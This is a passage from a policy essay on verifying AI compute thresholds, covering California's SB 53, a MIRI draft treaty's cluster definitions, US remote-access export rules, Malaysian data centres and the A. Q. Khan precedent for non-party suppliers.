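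Even the largest developers have no full verification duty under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since begun to build one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws in 2026 that create a framework for independent audits and a public registry of auditors.

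On 18 November 2026 California went further and recommended mandatory standards, continuous outside oversight and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, describes the same standards as binding every large frontier company, so it remains unclear whether the new plan would cover smaller companies.

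One of the recommendations comes close to a declaration of compute. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, which the state could cap. But the reporting companies would again be AI developers, and the plan as Wiblin describes it would give landlords and GPU clouds no new duties. None of it is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a law it passes in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028.

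Congress may copy the same gap. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in force. SB 53 stands for now because the federal attempts to override state AI laws (an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement) are not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

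### What counts as one cluster

A treaty could avoid the problem by binding whoever has the chips. Its drafters would then have to decide which chips to count together, because a duty that begins at a certain number of chips means little unless everyone counts them the same way.

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which is 15,840 trillion operations a second. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

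- they are physically in the same place;
- the connections between the machines have a total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

An inspector can check the first condition by walking through the building and the second by examining the network equipment. Checking the third requires evidence of what the chips do.

The first condition in the definition gives no distance and does not mention ownership. If ten small companies each keep eight H100s in one colocation hall and work independently, no company has more than 16 chips, but the room holds 80. Under a literal reading, the room contains a covered cluster that somebody must register. Each tenant could reply that it owns only eight chips, and the landlord that it owns none. If a state instead counted chips by owner, there would be nothing to register. Two member states could adopt these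 different readings in good faith and submit registers that nobody can compare.

In April 2026 a researcher at the same institute announced a change to the definition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that computing capacity alone is an insufficient test for hardware kept in small units. The amended definition covers any cluster that exceeds either the computing capacity limit or 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have that much memory.

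The second limit will determine whether many owners have to register. For example, eight chips that are as fast as an H100 but have twice the memory, 160 gigabytes each, reach the limit of 1,280 gigabytes exactly, and a ninth exceeds it. Under the original wording, the owner of nine such chips had only nine H100-equivalents and did not have to register. The amendment therefore reduces the number of owners left out for owning too little, without lowering the threshold of 16. It also means that declarations have to list chip models, because a total in H100-equivalents no longer shows whether a cluster is over the limit.

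### One rented cluster, five firms

Chips and models often belong to different companies, which makes it harder to say who has the verification duty. Anthropic's lease of a whole data centre from a rival involves two well-known firms, but smaller deals can involve more firms that are less well known.

Consider an invented cluster of 2,000 H100s in a member state. An investment fund bought the chips and leases them to a GPU cloud. The cloud operates them in a hall that it rents from a colocation landlord. A software company that sells training as a service hires the whole cluster for 60 days. Its client, an AI laboratory, supplies the code and the data and takes away the finished model. At 40% of peak speed the run comes to

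2,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is four times the draft treaty's ceiling and 4% of California's threshold. None of the five firms would have a duty under SB 53. But suppose the member state has adopted the treaty's ceiling and an official asks each firm why nobody declared the run.

| Firm | What it controls | What it could truthfully answer |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, power and cooling | It owns no chips and cannot log in to the machines |
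| Investment fund (owner) | Legal title to the chips | It has never run them and does not know who uses them |
| GPU cloud (operator) | The machines and the customer's account | It rented out chips, and the customer decided what to run |
| Software company (tenant) | The training job | It ran a client's code, and the model is not its own |
| Laboratory (developer) | Code, data and the finished model | It owns no chips and operated none |

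All five answers are true, but whether any of them is a defence depends on how the law words the duty. If the duty falls on the "owner", the fund must declare the chips. It can give their number and address from its lease, but it knows nothing about the run. If the duty falls on the "operator", the cloud provider can report hours of use and calculate from them that 2,000 chips at full speed for 60 days could have performed at most about 10^25 operations. This shows that the customer could have broken the ceiling, but not that it did, because the bill for 60 days of inference would look much the same. Customer checks by cloud providers could reduce this uncertainty.

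If the duty falls on whoever "trained" the model, the software company and the laboratory can each claim that the other did. SB 53 is better worded because it covers a person who has trained a frontier model "or initiated the training", which plausibly includes both. Each may still assume that the other has filed the report, so a careful drafter would name one of them as responsible if neither reports.

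The laboratory may also be the only party in the chain that knows whether the 60 days produced a new model or continued the training of an older one. The difference affects the total under SB 53, which adds later training to the original run. It matters even more under the draft treaty, where the limit for further training of an existing model is a tenth of the limit for a new one.

Under SB 53, a developer's revenue includes that of every company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same parent. A large corporation therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But the five firms in the example have no common owner and are connected only by contracts, so their revenues are counted separately, and the laboratory may be quite small.

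The draft by Scher and colleagues depends much less on anyone's answers. The cluster is far above 16 chips, so the state must register it whoever owns it, and inspectors with continuous access to the hall could check for training themselves. The weak point is registration. The treaty binds the state, which must choose a firm to hold responsible for a missing entry. If it chooses badly, inspectors from a rival power may find 2,000 unregistered chips and hear five true explanations. They could not easily tell muddled drafting from deliberate concealment, because a government hiding a cluster could offer the same five explanations.

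### Where to set the threshold

Every threshold leaves out some actors on purpose. California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

Cost is the most common argument for a high threshold. Michelle Lopes Maldonado made it in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written in 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Maldonado calls rules that cover too many models a "compliance tax" on developers whose work poses no catastrophic risk. The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant for a handful of models. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February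 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Inspectors are scarce. Wiblin, who favours strict rules, says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth, and there are far fewer laboratories than clusters. In the public data, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide belong to smaller or unknown owners. If these sat in clusters of 1,000, inspectors would have 3,400 sites to find and visit. In clusters of 100, they would have 34,000, and visiting each one once within two years would mean about 47 visits a day. The true mix of sizes is unknown, but if small clusters outnumber large ones, each step down in the threshold adds more sites than the one before.

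Privacy and research freedom are also reasons to exempt small compute owners. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100s, which they note cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would exempt nearly every private person. But a well-funded university group would have to register its machines and accept monitoring, even if it studied proteins or the weather. New York's exemption for academic research protects such groups from paperwork. In a treaty that bans large training runs, the same exemption would be a serious gap, because a university's cluster can train a forbidden model just as well as a company's.

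Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, they argue, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls just as fast. A threshold of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually matter, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven.

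The draft's limits on research are its most controversial part, but without them its threshold of 16 would be defensible for only a year or two. A treaty that limited chips but not research would have to keep lowering its threshold until it covered computers in people's homes, or accept that the threshold protects less each year.

CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that opposes thresholds based on company size, maintains that small firms can build risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers. Its members may simply want their smaller rivals to carry the same burden, but the point is sound, and it counts against SB 53's revenue test in particular. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford a compliance department, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do, and a laboratory with rich investors may have hardly any revenue. Brookings' *What is California's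 AI safety law* reports that critics also worry the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer with revenue just below $500 million has a strong reason to stay there, at least on paper.

As developers spend more, a fixed threshold catches more models that are no longer exceptional, and as algorithms improve, it also misses more models that would once have been at the frontier. If the threefold trend holds, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Grok 3 appeared would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by February 2027, well below California's threshold. Raising the threshold would miss more of these capable models, while lowering it would catch more unexceptional ones.

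Maldonado proposes defining frontier models by their capabilities and updating the definition regularly. That makes sense for a law about safety reports, but it would work badly in a treaty. A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training, and by then a ban has already failed. Two rivals could also keep arguing over test results, whereas they can both count chips. SB 53 itself favours definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. California's Department of Technology must consider both qualities when it recommends changes to the thresholds, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the choice of which companies to cover to shape California's management of AI risk for years.

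How low a threshold should be depends on how much harm an omission could do. If SB 53 leaves out a developer, the public lacks a safety report, but if a treaty leaves out a cluster, someone may train the model that the treaty exists to prevent. A compute treaty therefore needs much lower thresholds than California's. The best argument against them is the cost of inspection, and drafters can partly answer it by separating the duty to declare chips from the duty to admit inspectors. An owner can list a few dozen chips, with their address and serial numbers, in an afternoon, while continuous monitoring of the same chips could cost more than they are worth. A register with a low threshold would at least show inspectors where the small clusters are. They could then visit a random sample of these and save constant monitoring for the large ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies the same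 threshold of 16 to both duties, which is simpler and stricter but commits inspectors to thousands of sites before they have learned which ones matter.

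## States outside the agreement, and the suppliers and data centres in them

Under the general law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a low threshold does not bind a state that never joined. Such a state can ignore the training limit, keep no register of clusters and refuse to admit inspectors without breaching the agreement.

A state outside the agreement could train large models itself, supply chips or the equipment for making them, or host data centres that rent their chips to foreigners. Few countries matter in all three roles. The Netherlands is not a leading AI developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Malaysia has no frontier laboratory, but Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power there.

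### Developers outside the agreement

Almost any government could afford enough chips to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so about 325 of them would reach the ceiling in that time. They would cost about $10 million at the price that Scher and colleagues give.

A run of that size would break the limit but would still be far smaller than frontier training runs. To reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, a state would need about 32,500 H100s for the same 90 days, and the chips alone would cost about $1 billion. Many governments could afford that, but one outside the agreement would have trouble buying the chips if the members controlled the world's chip exports.

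Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, and they assume that the outsider can keep buying or renting chips.

An outsider's existing chips wear out, which MIRI, the institute behind the draft, counts in the agreement's favour, but better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. Suppose a state holds 10,000 H100s, cannot replace them and loses a fifth of them each year. After two years it has 6,400. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, those 6,400 chips can do what 57,600 could have done at the start. The draft would slow this improvement by banning much AI research in member states, though research could continue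 elsewhere. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years to cancel the members' advantage through better algorithms. It worries more about researchers moving abroad, because so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful would make a difference.

### Suppliers outside the agreement

China is the most important potential outsider that can make its own AI chips. The draft assumes that China joins, but China could refuse, or join and later withdraw. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share rises only to 6%.

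Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or that smugglers obtained, and half will use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling would help, but not enough to make Huawei competitive. Even if the amount of smuggled memory were ten times China's usable domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's compute.

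These figures are reassuring about a race between the two countries, but much less so about a ban. One per cent of Huawei's output for 2026 is 8,800 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, 27 times the draft's ceiling. Huawei's less mature software would probably lower that figure, but even at half the speed the run would be more than 13 times the ceiling. *A Narrow Path* sets a higher ceiling of 10^27, which China could exceed in 90 days only by using more than a third of Huawei's annual output on one model. An agreement without China might leave it well behind, but could not hold the world under a low ceiling.

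A smaller country outside the agreement would have to import its AI hardware. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and close US allies all joined, no other country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, because so few companies make the processors, the memory and the chipmaking machines. That is plausible for this decade, but only if the home countries of all these companies take part. For example, if South Korea stayed out and let its companies sell memory freely, their sales could ease the memory shortage that holds Huawei back.

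The United States is already having trouble with suppliers in friendly countries. American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The Match Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt American restrictions. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would give allies 150 days to impose comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the US Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign-made equipment.

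The bill is close to passing. Eastland reports in Business Standard that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet voted on this one. Negotiators softened the servicing terms, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

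The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). A Dutch lawmaker also complained that Washington wants to block European machines while letting some American companies sell AI chips to China. The complaint has some basis, since the Commerce Department began in January 2026 to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, though Nvidia has since stopped selling them there. A supplier is more likely to accept a restriction if the country asking for it bears a similar cost, and drafters of a compute agreement would face the same difficulty in persuading suppliers.

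Pressure can also backfire. Chinese factories already have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type than ASML's best, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A ban on new machines would not remove these. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses some of them to produce Huawei's newest AI processor, though only about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of the home market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year, and the bill would give them more customers. If they eventually replaced ASML, other countries would lose their influence over China's chip factories and one of their best ways of estimating how much those factories produce.

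### The A. Q. Khan network

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with a private network that supplied bomb-making equipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. He took designs for its centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the type of uranium a bomb needs, back to Pakistan. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its military enrichment programme did not violate it.

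Khan first built a network to buy for Pakistan, then used it to sell to others. From the late 1980s, he and his associates supplied centrifuge parts and designs to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya wanted a complete plant with about 10,000 centrifuges, which no single supplier could provide discreetly, so the network divided the work. A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge components. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies from parts they bought in Europe. A South African engineering firm built the piping system to feed gas into the centrifuges. Trading companies in Dubai ordered goods, collected them and forwarded them with misleading paperwork.

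Several of these countries belonged to the treaty, but its inspectors mainly accounted for nuclear material, which parts such as metal tubes do not contain. Export controls covered complete centrifuges and many of their specialised parts. The network avoided these controls by ordering simpler components, naming false buyers and choosing countries with weak laws. The Malaysian factory said it had believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry.

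American and British intelligence agencies, rather than inspectors, exposed the network. In October 2003, acting on their information, the authorities diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

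In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The Council used its power under the UN Charter to bind every member state, so the resolution applied even to countries that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each state must prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, secure related materials, and control exports, brokering and goods that pass through its ports. A committee of the Council collects reports from governments and helps them find assistance, but it cannot inspect anyone or impose penalties. States decide for themselves which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and many took years to act. Malaysia, for example, did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010.

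The precedent fits the trade in servers and computing power better than it fits chipmaking. A skilled workshop can make a centrifuge tube but not an advanced AI chip, so nobody is likely to make such chips in secret by spreading orders across small factories. But servers are easy to resell, and a broker can rent out computing power without moving any goods. A version of Resolution 1540 for chips could require every state to know its brokers and control re-exports. Like the original, it would cover private actors, so it would not stop a government from training a forbidden model itself.

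### The US rule on remote access

Chinese companies have been able to rent chips abroad that US rules would not let them buy. As Washington tightened export controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and companies built data centres there to serve the Chinese market, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, chose not to enforce restrictions that would have limited such rentals. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them, and it is the best current test of whether one state can enforce its rules on data centres in countries that have made no agreement with it about their chips.

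A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides on applications case by case.

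The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's TPP is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 newer chips, also exceed it.

Only the computing power that covered companies can use counts towards the limit. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese company without reaching the limit. Splitting a larger order between sites would not keep it under the limit if the sites pool their resources, because BIS adds up the capacity of such "linked data centres", even if only software connects them.

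Suppliers must pass the duty on to their customers. Suppose a server company sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Portugal. Before shipping, the company has to ask how the data centre screens its customers, and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre does not answer, BIS presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

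If the answers are satisfactory, the sale can go ahead without a licence under this part of the rule. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the supplier must still warn the Portuguese data centre company that it will need its own licence if it later provides more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer, even if no chip has moved.

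According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that a permitted customer is using the chips to train models for a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing this much access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS also announced that part of this was never legal. It now reads a 2023 rule as forbidding the unlicensed export of chips to a data centre if a company from a listed country uses more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had understood the rule differently to report themselves.

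Besides these worldwide controls, BIS now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. It considers smuggling through these countries unusually likely. Another National Law Review (2026) article explains that recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the product, quantity, destination and parties. Holland & Knight adds that a similar licence requirement now applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

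The worldwide control has one notable exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The data centre may provide covered companies with computing power for this purpose alone, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the requirement that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The definition is narrow, but the same chips could train a language model, so someone has to keep checking what they are used for.

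Even if everyone complies, the rule leaves out several kinds of actor that a compute agreement would want to reach.

| Actor | Why it stays outside the worldwide control |
|---|---|
| Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States | Nobody has exported the chips |
| Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres | Each data centre stays below the threshold |
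| Developer from a country that is not on the list | The control depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters |
| Data centre with chips that fall outside US export rules | BIS has no authority over the chips |
| Recommender system with Chinese customers | It is exempt if someone files a report |
| Data centre with a licence | BIS has approved the access |

The threshold would also be much too high for the draft by Scher and colleagues. If a Chinese company rents 750 H100s, just under the limit, and runs them at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, it can perform

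750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 2.3 times the draft's ceiling, and the company would pass 10^24 FLOP after 39 days. The draft would also require a state to register a cluster of just over 16 H100s, a fraction of the size at which the American rule begins. The American threshold is fairly strict for BIS's purpose of keeping large amounts of compute from rivals. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has formally repealed, would have let a customer import more than twice as much each year without a licence.

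The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress never passed it. That may soon change. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another measure headed for the defence bill, includes provisions on remote access by Chinese companies.

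For a compute agreement, the most promising part is that the duty follows the hardware. A Portuguese data centre must answer BIS's questions even if Portugal has signed nothing, because its operator needs American technology and wants to keep buying it. Members of an agreement could likewise attach a duty of declaration to every chip they sell to an outsider. But BIS has no inspectors in these data centres. It relies on companies to investigate their own customers and on its power to cut off future supplies, which works only while buyers cannot buy elsewhere.

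### What host governments know about their data centres

The host government may know even less than the supplier. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are operating. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. At about one kilowatt for each H100, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that half could run around 700,000 H100s if it ran nothing else. Much of it probably runs ordinary computing, and nobody has published a count of the chips.

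Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose who uses them. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of the buyers, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

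Johari plans a law requiring data centres to disclose their location, their operators and large cloud customers, their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The law would give Malaysia the beginnings of a national register even if it joined no treaty. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. But Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that data centres would have to declare only chips that fall under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Data centres could therefore leave chips from suppliers outside those controls undeclared, however large a model the chips could train.

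Electricity bills would help only a little in checking the declarations. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its full rating. At full rating, ten megawatts could supply about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. By TPP, the B200s would be worth about 22,700 H100s, so one site could have over 50% more computing power than another with the same bill. Cooling, networking and chips waiting to be installed add further uncertainty. A reliable count would need model names, serial numbers and visits, and Johari has not said whether the law will require any of them.

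Even an honest data centre operator may not know who uses the chips it houses. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that colocation companies may have little idea who the end users are. The American rule will now force many of them to ask who those users are.

Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to cap their Chinese business at 49%, just under the share that BIS now says was always the limit. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s could respect that cap and still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times as many as the new threshold allows without a licence.

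Malaysia has reason to cooperate, because the US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies (The Vanguard USA, 2026). But Chinese customers pay for much of Malaysia's data centre boom, which gives it reason not to be too strict. A host country outside a compute agreement would probably behave in the same way, enforcing the rules enough to keep its suppliers but not so strictly that it loses its customers.

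### The San Francisco Declaration

Some supplier and host states have instead joined an American-led partnership called Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026 ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, the supply-chain accord that preceded the Trump-Xi summit. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which they commit to a shared understanding of what needs protection, including the equipment and materials for making AI hardware. They also resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed groups would deal with supply-chain cooperation.

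The states that signed the agreement to secure AI supply chains would be useful members of a compute agreement. South Korea makes memory, Japan makes chipmaking tools, and Singapore and the Gulf states host data centres. Taiwan, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not sign. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

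Signing the declaration did not earn a country much trust. The day after Singapore joined, BIS named it among the five countries where it requires a licence because of the risk of diversion. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers also face new obstacles, because the rule leaves Israel off the list of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorised". By contrast, in July the Commerce Department approved the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The country gained that status through a bilateral deal that included a promise of investment in American data centres.

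China has objected to the declaration. A foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing opposes closed and exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported. If China sees a supplier group as a bloc against it, China could be harder to bring into a wider agreement, even though that agreement would need many of the same suppliers.

### How the draft would treat non-parties, and whether it could

The first article of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It would also oblige each party to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly requires nuclear-armed states not to help others get nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues want the stronger duty because they believe that superintelligence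 developed anywhere could be fatal to everyone.

Under the agreement MIRI describes, members would offer outsiders supervised computing power and other rewards for joining. Those who stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a state outside the agreement to continue such work would risk arrest.

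If a state still appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, the members could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, MIRI would accept destroying models, hardware and development programmes, with efforts to limit the harm. A member that wanted to leave would have to help neutralise its large clusters over 12 months and could still face these measures afterwards.

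Much of this is ordinary statecraft. A country can generally refuse to sell chips, and it can punish its own citizens for what they do abroad. Import bans may conflict with trade agreements, but those usually have exceptions for national security. The first article's rule that only parties may own powerful chips has a weaker legal basis, because outsiders never agreed to it. In law, the rule can only be a promise among the parties about what they will do.

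Using force would be much harder to justify. The UN Charter forbids it against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in 1981, it argued that it had acted in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The bombing did not end Iraq's nuclear effort, which continued in a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered a decade later.

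Attacking data centres in a state outside the agreement could also start a nuclear war if that state were Russia, India or Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. The attackers might also be wrong about their target, because they would have no inspectors inside and a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers. The United States and Britain made a similar mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that had already ended.

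MIRI replies that one misaligned superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war. If that is true and the danger is close, a government might reasonably break the law to prevent it. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, or doubts that anyone could recognise the dangerous project in time, will see the attack as the greater risk. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as models for dealing with defiant states, but the sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

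Members therefore have to rely mainly on export controls, which are most effective before an outsider has accumulated chips. To impose harsher measures, they could ask the Security Council for a binding resolution, which would apply to outsiders as Resolution 1540 did. The United States and China could not secure one by themselves, because Russia, France and Britain also have vetoes.

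## Chips diverted from their declared owners

Export controls work only as long as chips stay with the buyers named in the paperwork. If a buyer secretly passes the chips on, the rules still apply, but the officials who enforce them no longer know where the chips are. A compute agreement would have the same problem. The best evidence on how many chips could be secretly diverted comes from US controls on sales to China.

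### How far export controls resemble an agreement

Both depend on a record of who has the chips, which is only as reliable as the information that sellers, buyers and inspectors enter. Many of the same firms would also be involved, including Nvidia, server makers, resellers and data centres in Southeast Asia.

The comparison is weakest inside China, which opposes the controls. Chinese law does not forbid selling the restricted chips, so dealers there advertise them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) adds that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what American investigators can do in the country. If China joined a compute agreement, it would itself have a duty to find undeclared chips and let foreign inspectors in. Fewer chips should then go missing if the Chinese government wanted to comply.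 If it wanted to cheat, it could protect the smugglers, and more chips might go missing than today.

Transit countries would also have new duties. Singapore has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does act against fraud under its own laws, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. If it joined an agreement, it would have to enforce the common rules.

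The US controls also apply mainly to transfers. An exporter has to ask where chips are going, but the later owner generally has no duty to keep reporting that it still has them. Under the registers in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an owner who had secretly sold chips would have to report falsely, at least four times a year, that it still had them.

However, until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent large numbers of restricted chips abroad, which presumably reduced the demand for smuggled ones. An agreement that monitored rented chips too would close off that alternative, and some customers might turn to smugglers.

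### Epoch AI's two estimates

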